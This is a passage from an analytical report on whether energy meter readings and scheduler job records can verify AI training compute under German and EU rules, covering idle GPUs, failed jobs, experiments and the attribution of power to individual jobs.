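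Other parts of the Act produce more detailed data. Section 12 requires operators to continuously measure the power and energy demand of a data center's essential components, and it places a corresponding duty on companies that run their own IT equipment in someone else's building. Section 13 requires data center operators to publish a yearly report, including total electricity consumption and PUE, and send it to the government. Dividing total consumption by PUE gives the building's IT energy, but the report doesn't break this down by customer.

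The amendment would delete Section 15. The only reason the Bundesregierung gives is to cut red tape, and the bill's general aim is to reduce national rules to the minimum that EU law requires. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems, objected that customers need the figures to improve their efficiency and prepare their own sustainability reports. Customers could still ask for the data in their contracts, but small customers would have little bargaining power.

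Continuous measurement would remain compulsory after the deletion, including for companies with at least 50 kW of their own IT equipment in someone else's data center. These companies would also have to help the data center operator complete its yearly report. The federal export control office, which enforces the Act, would spot-check the reports and could demand evidence within four weeks.

The bill would also make less of the information public. It would add an exemption for trade secrets, which the current Act lacks. The government would have to keep the reported data confidential, but could use or share them for research. For any other purpose, it could disclose only aggregated, anonymous data unless those affected consented. An AI regulator that wanted a named building's figures would therefore probably need consent or its own legal power.

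The bill was not yet law in late October 2026. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, held the first reading on the night of 24–25 September, according to *Bitkom zur Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (2026), a press release from a digital industry association. Oder (2026) reported in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that environmental groups and the industry disagreed over the looser rules before a committee hearing in October. On 23 October, Burtscher expected the Bundestag to pass the bill in November. Section 15 remains in force until an amendment takes effect.

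Compliance with the existing reporting duty is poor. Burtscher counted 319 named and 166 anonymous entries in the public register of data centers that the government opened in August 2026, but an estimated 2,000 data centers had to report. That estimate may be too high, because it appears to include every site with a connection above 100 kW, and the duty starts at a larger size. Even so, most operators probably had not complied.

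### What the EU asks of operators and customers

Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 sets out what EU data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report under the Energy Efficiency Directive. Their operators report once a year to a European database, either directly or through a national system. The required data include total energy use, the energy used by IT equipment, server capacity, storage capacity and four measures of data traffic.

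A colocation operator can read the energy figures from its own meters, but it depends on its customers, who own the servers, for the capacity and traffic figures. The regulation allows for some gaps by letting the operator estimate total storage capacity from equipment that accounts for at least 90% of the power demand of the new storage devices in the building, according to a webinar for operators by Data Center Group (2024), a German data center company.

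The capacity figures would help little in checking an AI developer, even if every customer supplied them. Dietrich (2025) explains in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, a note for the data center advisory firm Uptime Institute, that server capacity means performance on a CPU benchmark, and that operators have to report it only for equipment installed after 6 June 2024. GPUs do most of the arithmetic in AI training, and a CPU benchmark doesn't measure their performance.

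Yearly totals also cover too long a period to isolate a training run of two to four months. If a tenant's IT equipment used 80 GWh in a year, it could have drawn a steady 9 MW to answer queries, or 37 MW for 90 days of training and nothing for the rest of the year. A run that lasted from November to February would be split between two reports. Under the German deadline of 31 March, an inspector would not see the yearly total that includes a run started in January 2026 until almost 15 months after the run began. Neither the German nor the EU rules require an operator to name a job or give its dates.

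### Why tenants withhold the data

Dietrich reports that several hyperscale companies declined to give even their yearly figures to the EU database or to their colocation landlords. The companies also told landlords not to report on any building where they were the only tenant.

A building's total consumption reveals little about any one tenant when many share the building, but when there is only one, the total is that tenant's consumption. Leaving out that tenant's name may not conceal much if the building's location is well known. Single-tenant buildings are also the most useful to an inspector.

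The main objection is that the submitted data could become public. The European Commission is supposed to keep it confidential, and in February 2025 it assured operators that the database was secure. But the Netherlands had passed a law requiring public release and had posted all of its 2024 reporting forms, and operators feared that other countries would do the same.

Publishing a site's IT energy could expose commercial information. A competitor, like an inspector, can combine that figure with the likely type of chip to estimate a rival's computing capacity at the site, and yearly totals would show how fast that capacity is growing. A cloud company that leased a building mainly for one customer could also reveal something about that customer.

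Contracts have been another obstacle. One colocation operator told Dietrich that several hyperscale and corporate customers had rejected clauses requiring them to provide data and help with compliance. Confidentiality was one reason, but some tenants also believed that the legal duty rested on the landlord alone. Dietrich considers this a mistake, because the landlord can't fulfill the duty without its tenants' help. The cooperation duty in the German bill would settle this question in German law, though not necessarily in practice.

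Some data was also missing because the rules did not define how to measure server capacity or traffic. Equinix, a large colocation company, gave its tenants incorrect definitions of the server and storage figures, and another operator considered sending its tenants a general request, hoping nobody would answer. These problems mostly affect the capacity figures. The energy readings that an inspector needs are easier to define and collect.

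Dietrich proposes that companies running IT equipment report its capacity themselves, under an anonymous identifier, once they have more than roughly 100 to 250 kW installed. They would break the figures down by data center, and national authorities would keep them confidential. If the same system covered energy, it could supply a yearly total for each tenant at each site without going through the landlord. To check a particular developer, an inspector would still need the national authority to have a key linking the identifier to the company.

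## How much electricity goes to idle machines, failed jobs and experiments?

A submeter can isolate one AI developer's electricity, but much of it may contribute nothing to the model the developer releases. Some machines sit idle, jobs stall, crashes destroy hours of training, and researchers test ideas they later drop. Before subtracting any of this energy, an inspector has to know whether the chips used it for computation and whether the results ended up in the finished model.

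| Overhead | Did the chips execute operations? | Does the result survive in the final model? |
|---|---|---|
| Unallocated machines | Almost none | There is no result |
| Pauses inside a running job | Very few | There is no result |
| Work lost to failures and restarts | Yes, for the lost training; few during the restart | No, the job has to repeat the lost training |
| Experiments before the final run | Yes | Usually only as lessons for the staff |

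Idle and stalled machines use electricity without computing much, so converting their energy to computation at a working chip's rate overstates the run's size. Training lost to failed jobs and experiments also involves computation, often on the same chips and at similar power, so a total energy figure isn't enough to separate this work from the final run.

### Machines without work

Lei and colleagues made the most detailed recent measurements of idle GPUs. They monitored 756 Nvidia GPUs on an academic AI cluster for 31 days in February and March 2026, recording each GPU's power, computing and memory activity, and data moving in and out once a second. They matched these readings to the records of the scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs.

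Lei and colleagues distinguish three GPU states. In deep idle, the GPU has no program loaded and draws its baseline power. In execution-idle, a program is loaded, but computing and memory activity stay below 5% and data traffic stays below 1 GB per second. They counted these pauses only if they lasted at least five seconds. In active execution, a program is loaded and activity is above either limit. In one job on an L40S, a mid-range data center GPU, power was about 110 W in execution-idle and fell to about 35 W in deep idle once the program ended.

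The 756 GPUs used 74,491 kWh in total, an average of about 132 W each. That was 41.6% of what they would have used running at their rated power around the clock. Users' jobs accounted for 93% of the energy, and unused GPUs for the other 7%.

An energy estimate that assumes GPUs always draw their rated power can be far too high. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) points out that Meta's reports on its Llama models assumed full GPU power throughout training. The error is smaller for a large training run than for a mixed academic cluster, because the training run keeps its GPUs much busier.

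The 7% covers only the GPUs, but other components use most of an idle server's power. Latif and colleagues measured an idle eight-GPU server drawing 1.86 kW. If each GPU drew 72.5 W, as Vercellino and colleagues recorded for an idle H100, the eight together would have accounted for less than a third of that. The other components draw power whether or not anyone has reserved the machine.

Unallocated machines use a small share of a busy cluster's energy. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reported average utilization of 83% and 85% on two of Meta's research clusters. If one server in six stood idle at 1.86 kW while the others trained at 7.92 kW, the idle servers would use about 4.5% of the servers' total energy. If half stood idle, they would use 19%.

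### Pauses inside a running job

A job can hold a GPU for hours without using it. Lei and colleagues studied jobs that lasted at least two hours, which used 91% of all job energy. GPUs in these jobs spent 24% of their time in deep idle, for example while a job downloaded a model before loading its program, but this used only 7% of the jobs' energy. They spent another 15% of their time in execution-idle, which used 10% of the energy, and the remaining 61% in active execution, which used 83%.

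With deep idle excluded, execution-idle accounted for 19.7% of the time a program was loaded and 10.7% of the energy used during that time. The share depended heavily on the kind of work. In the table, "serving" means answering queries from users who are waiting, and "batch inference" means running a model over a fixed set of inputs.

| Type of work | Execution-idle share of time | Execution-idle share of energy |
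|---|---|---|
| Academic serving | 61% | 48% |
| Batch inference | 12% | 7% |
| Training | 13% | 6% |
| Other | 5% | 3% |

Serving has the highest share because operators keep the model loaded between queries so it can answer quickly. To see whether commercial services behave the same way, Lei and colleagues replayed public request records derived from OpenAI, Qwen and Azure services on L40S GPUs. Between 7% and 65% of the energy was used in the gaps between requests, depending on the record. The tests used a single 13-billion-parameter model, so a real service could differ a good deal.

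Power stays high during a pause because the GPU's clocks keep running fast. Lei and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer chose this so that work can resume without delay. In a separate test, they extended a pause to 2,048 seconds (about 34 minutes), and power still had not fallen to the baseline. The median pause on the cluster was 9 seconds, and 1% of pauses lasted longer than about 14 minutes.

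The 10.7% also depends on the five-second minimum for counting a pause. A one-second minimum raises it to 13.9%, and a ten-second minimum lowers it to 8.0%. The 10.7% is an average, and jobs varied widely. About one in eight used more than half of its energy in execution-idle.

The same work can therefore use quite different amounts of electricity. In a serving test with eight GPUs, Lei and colleagues concentrated the requests on a few of them and left the others idling at low power. This used 56% as much energy as spreading the requests evenly, with almost the same average GPU utilization, though users waited longer for answers. An inspector who knew the average utilization but not how the operator distributed the work could misjudge the energy by nearly a factor of two.

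### Why a developer's cluster may differ

Lei and colleagues caution that the academic cluster they studied does not represent industry fleets. Its users run short tests, debugging sessions and many unrelated projects. Its hardware also differs from that of industry fleets. Only 24 of the 756 GPUs were H100s and eight were newer B200s, while more than half were L40 or L40S models. The L40S lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between GPUs, so it exchanges data over slower links. Heavy traffic on the ordinary link between a server's GPUs and its processors preceded 48% of all pauses.

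Large training jobs on better-connected hardware pause less. On SAKURAONE, a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s, Konishi and colleagues found that jobs on 17 to 32 servers spent only 1.1% of their GPU time below 20% utilization. They also profiled one GPU during a benchmark that trains a 175-billion-parameter model. It was idle for 1.9% of each training step when the job used 256 GPUs and 2.7% when it used 512. Those gaps are too short to count as execution-idle under a five-second rule.

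The 6% for academic training is therefore probably too high for the main stage of a large run. But it may be too low for reinforcement learning, in which some GPUs generate answers while others wait to train on them. Morrison and colleagues saw this waiting with Olmo 3, a family of language models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The training GPUs were idle about 75% of the time and drew 130 to 220 W each, compared with an estimated 600 W for those generating answers. Generating a batch of answers took about eight times as long as the training step that used it.

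The waiting GPUs added little to the total for Olmo 3. In the 32-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, answer generation took 87% of the energy used in the stages specific to that model, but those stages made up about 6% of the energy for its final training. A developer that puts a much larger share of its computation into reinforcement learning could use more electricity on waiting GPUs.

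### Failed and cancelled jobs

When a job ends, the scheduler records whether it completed, failed, ran out of time or was cancelled by its user. Several studies have added up the machine time or energy used by jobs in each category, and the results appear to show a great deal of waste.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers 4,704 A100 GPUs at Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory data center, from March to August 2023. Cancelled jobs held more than 60% of the GPU resources, failed jobs about 10%, and completed jobs 20% to 30%.

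Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter*, measured energy instead of GPU time on a Dutch national computing cluster in 2022 and found that about half of the energy went to jobs that ended unsuccessfully. Many of these jobs had reached their time limit, and the scheduler's label doesn't show how much useful output they had saved by then. The cluster ran mostly general scientific work on GPUs sold for desktop computers, so the result is weak evidence of the share at a present-day AI developer.

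More recent figures from SAKURAONE cover a project that ended in March 2025. Konishi and colleagues found that cancelled jobs took 73.5% of the GPU time. Failed jobs took 0.3%, even though 16.9% of all jobs failed, because most failures came early.

Konishi and colleagues explain the high share of cancellations as normal practice. Nobody knows in advance how many steps a model needs, so the staff set a generous maximum, watch the model's error during training, and stop the job when the model has stopped improving or the training is no longer productive. The Acme team also cancelled jobs to adjust settings after a loss spike, a sudden rise in the model's error that does not go away. Other jobs there did waste GPU time, because a hardware fault had stalled them without producing an error message and they kept their GPUs until somebody noticed.

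### What survives a cancelled job

A checkpoint can preserve nearly all of a cancelled job's work. Suppose a job saves the model every 500 steps and the staff cancel it at step 10,200 to change a setting. A new job then continues from the checkpoint saved at step 10,000. The scheduler records a cancelled job of 10,200 steps, but the new job repeats only 200 of them, about 2%. The other 10,000 steps contributed to the final model, so subtracting the whole cancelled job would exclude computation that was part of the training run.

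Long training runs almost always consist of several jobs. On Meta's two clusters, the scheduler ended any job after seven days, so a 90-day run would have needed at least 13 jobs, even without faults. The scheduler may mark only the final job as completed, or possibly none if staff stop training early.

Staff lose more work if they return to an older checkpoint, which they may do after a loss spike because the latest checkpoint may already contain the problem. They also lose more when checkpoints are further apart. The Acme team lost substantial progress while training an early 104-billion-parameter model. A month later, it lost much less while training a 123-billion-parameter model with more frequent checkpoints and a feature that saved the current state before a job ended.

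A cancelled job was in effect an experiment if no later job resumes from any of its checkpoints. An inspector therefore needs to know which checkpoint each job started from and which later jobs used its output.

### How much training a failure destroys

Kokolis and colleagues studied 11 months of operation on Meta's two clusters, which had a total of about 24,000 A100 GPUs. Hardware failures ended 0.2% of the jobs on the larger cluster, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of its GPU runtime. Here too, most of those jobs' work had been saved in checkpoints.

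A failure costs a job time in two ways. The job has to repeat the training since its last checkpoint, and it has to start up again. Saving checkpoints also takes time, whether or not anything fails. For a long, high-priority job that rarely waits in a queue, Kokolis and colleagues approximate the productive share of its time as

Productive share ≈ [1 − f × (u + c/2)] ÷ (1 + w/c)

where f is the number of failures per minute for the whole job, u is the restart time, c is the interval between checkpoints, and w is the time for which training pauses at each checkpoint, all in minutes. The c/2 is there because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Longer intervals mean fewer pauses but more repeated training, and the best compromise is roughly

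c = √(2w/f)

Larger jobs fail more often because a job's failure rate, f, is the number of servers multiplied by the failure rate of one server. Meta's larger cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days. At that rate, a job on 1,000 servers, or 8,000 GPUs, would fail about every 3.7 hours. The table shows the effect of these failures, assuming a five-minute restart and two different checkpoint pauses.

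| | Five-minute pause | Ten-second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checkpoints | 47 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Time spent on training that is lost | 10.6% | 1.9% |
| Time spent restarting | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Time spent saving checkpoints | 8.4% | 1.8% |
| Productive time | 79% | 94% |

The ten-second pause is thirty times shorter than the five-minute one. That is plausible because the Acme team made checkpointing 3.6 to 58.7 times faster by saving in the background while training continued.

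The hardware ran operations at the normal rate during the training that was lost, but very few while restarting and saving. It would therefore have executed about 13% more training operations than the finished model needed with five-minute pauses (10.6 ÷ 79), and about 2% more with ten-second pauses.

The size of these losses in today's biggest runs is hard to estimate. Jobs with 1,024 GPUs on Meta's larger cluster averaged 7.9 hours before a failure. Kokolis and colleagues projected 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for 131,072. A developer could not train with 131,072 GPUs and checkpoints 47 minutes apart, so it would have to save much more often or build software that keeps training when some machines fail.

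SAKURAONE had 21 faults on 100 servers in the first three months of 2025, or about 2.3 per thousand server-days. Meta's smaller cluster had nearly the same rate, although the two teams counted failures differently. SAKURAONE's faults fell from 13 in January to three in March as the new equipment settled in, so a failure rate from a cluster's first weeks would overstate the losses for a run that began later.

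### Experiments before the final run

Experiments are a much larger overhead than failures. Company accounts suggest that final runs make up a minority of R&D spending, and open-model projects have published more detailed figures.

Olmo 3 includes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each in "Instruct" and "Think" versions. Morrison and colleagues accounted for the whole project, including synthetic data (training text generated by other models). The table's energy figures for development and synthetic data were calculated by dividing the project's reported carbon emissions by the emissions per kilowatt-hour.

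| Part of the project | GPU-hours | Energy including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 6.85 million | 8.3 GWh |
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | 1.9 GWh |
| Synthetic data | 4.87 million, on different chips | 2.0 GWh |
| Total | | 12.3 GWh |

Excluding synthetic data, development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues included failed runs in development, so its share would probably be somewhat lower if they had counted those runs separately. They also estimated energy use instead of reading it from a facility meter. They measured the power of the GPUs used for training, multiplied it by 1.74 to include other computing equipment, and multiplied the result by a PUE of 1.2.

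Development made up 68.5% of GPU-hours in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and more than 90% in the later stages. The final runs of those later stages are short, but the team tried many versions of each before choosing one.

The overhead seems to have grown as training became more complicated. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) examined earlier models from the same series, with up to 13 billion active parameters, and put development at about half of the total. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the additional stages, because each has its own settings and data to test. They count at least six development cycles for Olmo 3, compared with one for a project with only pretraining.

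Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy, so GPUs drew on average only about 8% less power during development than during the final runs. That gap is much smaller than the extra waiting and debugging in research might suggest. At least in this project, GPU-hours were a good guide to how the energy divided between development and final runs.

The largest run in the project, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model, used 1.4 GWh. At 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, that corresponds to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training cluster used 10.3 GWh over the whole project, which corresponds to 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who attributed all of that energy to the largest run would overestimate its compute about sevenfold and conclude that the model was close to the EU's threshold.

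### What the law counts as training

Whether an inspector should subtract the experiments depends on what the law means by training computation. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes computation for all activities before deployment that are meant to improve the model, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says the field still needs standard methods for measuring this total.

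Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for applying the recital, a developer should count all computation that contributed to a model's abilities when deciding whether the model reaches the 10²⁵ threshold. For models below the threshold, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributed to updating the parameters.

The exemption for exploratory research covers an experiment only if it contributed nothing but knowledge to the released model. If the developer uses the experiment's parameters as the starting point for the final model, or averages them with those of other models, the computation that produced them counts.

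Some very large jobs are also exempt. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, called the parent. The Commission does not require the developer to count the parent's training in the smaller model's total, or the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. A facility meter could therefore record the electricity for a very large training run that the developer is allowed to leave out of the smaller model's total, although the parent would have its own total.

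Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, unlike private synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. The annex on training computation doesn't mention the answers a model generates during its own reinforcement learning, but the general rule presumably includes them because they serve as training material.

The final run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, together with its shared base, took 1.6 GWh, or 13% of the project's energy. If the synthetic data had been private and all of it had gone into this one model, the total would be 3.6 GWh, or 30%. Most of the remaining energy went to development, which the Commission would largely exclude. The project's other final runs produced separate models.

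### Steps that a crash erased

The Commission's annex does not mention training steps that are lost in a crash and have to be repeated. The lost steps updated the parameters, but those updates are not in the final model. One could argue for counting them or leaving them out, and the two estimation methods the Commission accepts can give different answers.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they were in use, their peak speed and their average utilization. If the developer uses the full running time, the result includes repeated steps. The other method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A developer who takes the token count from the training plan would leave out this repeated work. With the five-minute checkpoint pauses in the example above, the methods would differ by about 13%. That is within the Commission's 30%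 margin, so the difference matters mainly for a model very close to the threshold or a run that lost an unusually large amount of work.

A treaty meant to limit what a group of chips can do might count every operation the hardware executes, including experiments and repeated steps. Inspectors would then have no reason to subtract the energy these use. The EU rule, however, concerns one model at a time, so an inspector applying it has to subtract the energy used by experiments.

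### Subtracting idle energy only once

Idle energy needs different treatment from the energy used by failed jobs and experiments, because idle chips execute hardly any operations. An inspector can subtract idle energy from the IT energy or use a lower rate to convert energy into operations, but should not do both.

Suppose a run used 6% of its energy during pauses, and its chips averaged 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule over the entire run, pauses included. Multiplying that rate by the full energy gives the run's total FLOP. Subtracting the 6% first would make the estimate 6% too low, because the average already accounts for the pauses. If the rate came from a short benchmark on chips that were busy throughout, the inspector would have to subtract the pause energy, or the estimate would be about 6% too high.

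Unallocated machines are simpler to account for. They were not part of the run, so a rate measured on the run does not include them, and their energy belongs in the other load. However, it is hard to find out which machines were unallocated and when, because a GPU that a job has reserved but not started using draws the same baseline power as one that nobody has reserved.

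## Can job records account for the whole meter reading?

A cluster's scheduler logs which machines each job held and when. An operator can match these records with power readings from the same machines to calculate each job's energy use, then add up the results. If the sum is close to the tenant's submeter reading, the records account for most of the tenant's electricity. Dividing the training run's energy by the total then gives the run's share.

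### Adding up the jobs

The calculation has five steps:

1. For each job, look up the machines it held and its start and end times.
2. Add up the power readings from those machines over that period to get the job's energy.
3. Add the energy of machines that had no job.
4. Add the energy of network switches, storage systems and other shared equipment.
5. Subtract the sum from the meter reading. Whatever is left is the remainder.

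Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato (2026), in *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures*, published the data needed to check this for a research data center in Trieste, Italy, with about 70 servers. For 28 days they took most readings once a second, and measured power at the rack sockets and on the building's electrical lines every 30 seconds. Anyone can match these readings to job records from Slurm, a widely used scheduler, by machine name and time.

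They built their own recording system because ordinary monitoring software allows gaps, samples at uneven intervals and thins out old data. An inspector who asks for last year's readings may therefore get averages too coarse to match with short jobs. Coarse timing matters little for long jobs. If a job lasts a week, errors of 30 seconds at its start and end change its calculated energy by about 0.01%.

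Slurm can also store each job's energy use. According to *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025), Slurm accepts readings from processors, a server's built-in power sensor or external wattmeters, but an administrator has to turn on the right plug-in first.

Suppose ten servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, share one submeter for a day. Job A trains a model on six servers for 24 hours. Job B fine-tunes another model on two servers for ten hours, and job C answers queries on one server all day. The tenth server runs no job.

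| Load | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 6 servers × 24 hours × 8 kW | 1,152 kWh |
| Job B | 2 servers × 10 hours × 6 kW | 120 kWh |
| Job C | 1 server × 24 hours × 5 kW | 120 kWh |
| Idle servers | 52 server-hours × 1.86 kW | 97 kWh |
| Switches and storage | 24 hours × 4 kW | 96 kWh |
| Sum | | 1,585 kWh |
| Submeter reading | | 1,700 kWh |
| Remainder | | 115 kWh |

The job records account for 93% of the meter reading, leaving 115 kWh unexplained. Inaccurate sensors could account for part of this, since Pasianotto and colleagues cite differences of about 5% between servers' built-in power sensors and external wattmeters. An error of that size would account for 74 kWh, and losses in cables and power distribution might account for the rest. But 115 kWh is also enough for a server missing from the records to train at 8 kW for more than 14 hours.

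An inspector who trusts the server readings but can't explain the remainder could get an upper limit for job A by counting the remainder as part of it. Job A's energy use would then be between 1,152 and 1,267 kWh, a run share of 68% to 75%. At 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, that is 1.2 to 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Without the records, the run share could have been anywhere from zero to 100%.

### What GPU readings leave out

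Operators often have power readings only from the GPUs, or from the GPUs and CPUs. *Coca4ai* (Gay, Bilinski and Ligozat, 2024) compared such readings with those from external wattmeters on a small French research cluster. Over 20 days, the GPU and CPU readings totaled 152 kWh, while 569 kWh was attributed to the same jobs using the wattmeters. The cluster had older GPUs, many of them underused, so the rest of each server accounted for a large part of the total.

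The gap is smaller on a busy modern server. Pasianotto and colleagues measured a server with eight H100s while it answered queries. When a large model ran on all eight GPUs, they used 58% of the server's energy, the CPUs used 11%, and fans, memory, drives and the connections between GPUs used the other 31%. When a smaller model ran on only two GPUs, those two used 31% of the energy, partly because the six idle GPUs also drew power. Including cooling, the true energy use was 2.4 to 4.6 times the figure reported for the active GPUs.

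The fully used server's total energy was 1.7 times its GPU energy, close to the factor of 1.74 that Morrison and colleagues used for Olmo 3. The ratio is higher for underused servers. An inspector has to use a conversion rate that covers the same equipment as the energy figure. The illustrative rate of 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule is based on whole-server power, so applying it to GPU energy alone would make the compute estimate 42% too low for the fully used server.

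Without whole-server readings, researchers often use the manufacturer's rated power instead. In 2024, Latif and colleagues stress-tested an H100 server, which drew 7.97 kW with only the GPUs loaded and 8.43 kW with the CPUs loaded too. Its power draw during language model training came within 6% of the full stress test. For this server, a record showing an average of 10 kW would therefore be suspicious, even though it is below the rated 10.2 kW.

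Newkirk and colleagues combined these measurements with benchmark data from clusters of up to 64 H100 servers to estimate the average power of a server in training:

P = 1.86 + β × log(x) ÷ (5.11 + log(x))

P is in kilowatts, the logarithm is to base 10, and x is the FLOP each server performs in one training step. The 1.86 is the server's idle power, and β is 6.89 for language models and 6.28 for image classifiers. For the 13-billion-parameter model that Latif and colleagues trained, the formula gives 7.3 kW, compared with a measured average of 7.8 kW.

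This formula's energy estimates had an average error of 11.4%. Using the server's rated power gave an average error of 37%, generally overestimating, and using only the GPUs' rated power gave 27%. On four training runs not used to fit the formula, its error was 5.4%. Newkirk and colleagues also applied it to a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days and got about 49 GWh, including cooling and losses, whereas the rated power would have given 68 GWh.

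The formula works best for busy servers. Newkirk and colleagues left the inefficient image-classifier run out of the fit because its GPUs spent so much time waiting for data. For that run, the formula gives about 6.2 kW, but the server averaged 4.6 kW. The formula also can't be used in reverse to find computation from power, because raising x a hundredfold, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, increases the estimated power by only about 2%.

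Even direct readings need checking. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) warns that GPUs' built-in counters may filter their readings in undocumented ways. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 GPUs, where the racks' power supplies consistently overreport power. Meta corrects these readings using more accurate sensors on the panels that feed the racks, but each panel feeds several racks, so its sensor can't separate two jobs running on different racks it feeds.

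### Storage and cooling

Storage energy is easier to include in the total than to divide among jobs. In Trieste, 23 storage servers drew about 9.2 kW with no test running and about 9.65 kW during heavy writing, an increase of 5%. Nearly all of their energy use therefore depended on how long they were switched on rather than on what any job did.

Splitting storage energy by data traffic would also depend on where the operator measured the traffic. Pasianotto and colleagues found that when a program made many small writes to mechanical disks, the disks moved about a thousand bytes for every byte the program wrote. An operator can avoid the problem by listing storage as a separate load, which an inspector can leave out of the run's computation, as with shared cooling.

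Cooling can distort a comparison with the facility meter. The PUE in Trieste varied between 1.25 and 1.60 during the 28 days and tended to rise with the outdoor temperature. At those values, the 1,585 kWh of IT energy used by the ten servers in the example would add between 1,981 and 2,536 kWh to a facility meter. That 555 kWh difference is almost five times the unexplained 115 kWh, so using a yearly average PUE would make the remainder meaningless. The inspector should use a submeter or a PUE measured over the same period.

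### Several jobs on one server

The example also assumed that each job had its servers to itself. On a shared server, the built-in sensor measures all the jobs together. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that such a reading overstated one job's energy by a factor of about 11. Subtracting the server's idle power didn't correct this, because the reading still included other users' jobs on the remaining GPUs.

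Eich, Erdmann and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources*, describe a more careful method. They run a 13-server cluster at RWTH Aachen University for physics research and teaching. Metered power strips measure 12 of the servers, while the GPUs and CPUs report their own energy. Whatever remains of a server's total is overhead, such as memory and fans. Each job's energy then has three parts:

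Job's energy = GPU share + CPU share + overhead share

The GPU share depends on how heavily each job uses the GPUs, which the system checks ten times a second. The CPU share is proportional to the job's share of the server's total CPU use while it runs. The overhead share is proportional to the job's running time.

Suppose a server uses 2 kWh in an hour: 1 kWh in the GPUs, 0.4 kWh in the CPUs and 0.6 kWh in overhead. Job X accounts for 90% of the GPU use and 25% of the CPU use, and job Y accounts for the rest. If the overhead is split equally, X's share is 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.3 kWh, and Y's is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7 kWh.

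Eich and colleagues also show users a version that assigns each job the whole overhead, as if it had the server to itself. X would then get 1.6 kWh and Y 1.0 kWh, a total of 2.6 kWh for a server that used 2 kWh. This version may encourage users to think about the equipment they occupy, but only the first can match a meter reading. Both leave out the network, shared storage and login machines.

As a check, Eich and colleagues looked at jobs that had a server to themselves, where the job's energy should equal the server's total. Most results were close to that total, but some were much too low, mainly for the first job after a long idle period, because the GPU usage figure missed short bursts of activity. Eich and colleagues estimated that the calibrated readings were accurate to 10% or better.

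They also trained a neural network to estimate a server's power from its jobs, using the power-strip readings as the correct answers. The inputs were the average CPU and GPU use, the server's identity, the number of jobs, the number using a GPU, and how long those GPU jobs had been running. The data covered seven weeks at one-minute intervals. On test data from the same period, the correlation between estimated and measured power was 94%, and the estimated total energy was off by 2%.

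That 2% is probably too optimistic for the cluster's everyday energy use. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in a total. The network tended to overestimate the lowest power levels, but Eich and colleagues had discarded 90% of the entries with no CPU or GPU use. In one 11-day period, the servers were idle about 90% of the time.

Such a model can fill a gap where a server has no meter, as Eich and colleagues did for their thirteenth server. However, an inspector shouldn't treat the estimate as independent evidence, because it comes from the job records and a false record would produce a false estimate that matches it.

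### Several jobs on one GPU

When jobs share a GPU, the operator has only one power reading for all of them. *Berth* (2026) describes several ways of sharing an Nvidia GPU. In time slicing, jobs take turns that are usually much shorter than the interval between power readings, so each reading averages over several jobs. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service lets several jobs run at once on the same processing units. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into as many as seven partitions, each with its own processing units and memory.

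With MIG, the GPU reports how busy each partition is, which makes computation easy to divide, but it reports power only for the whole chip. Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, tried to divide that power between partitions on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU that draws about 85 W when idle and about 450 W at peak.

They first split the idle power by size among the partitions that have jobs. A statistical model then estimates how much additional power each partition would use if it ran alone. In one test with two language models, the estimated total exceeded the measured power by about 40%. To correct this, Vamja and colleagues scaled the estimates to fit the measurement:

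Partition's active power = its estimate ÷ sum of estimates × measured active power

Suppose a GPU draws 285 W, including 85 W of idle power, while running jobs on a two-slice and a three-slice partition. The partitions get 34 W and 51 W of the idle power. The model estimates their active power at 126 W and 189 W, a total of 315 W, but the measured active power is 200 W. Scaling the estimates to match reduces them to 80 W and 120 W, so the partitions' totals become 114 W and 171 W.

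The result now matches the meter reading exactly, but nobody can check whether the division between jobs is right. Vamja and colleagues found that two workloads running together can draw less power than the sum of what each draws alone, and there is no obvious way to decide which one should be credited with the saving. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (Lipe, Karia and colleagues, 2026) likewise measured a non-linear relation between an A100's power and how much of the GPU was in use. As with shared cooling, the power a job adds depends on which jobs are already running.

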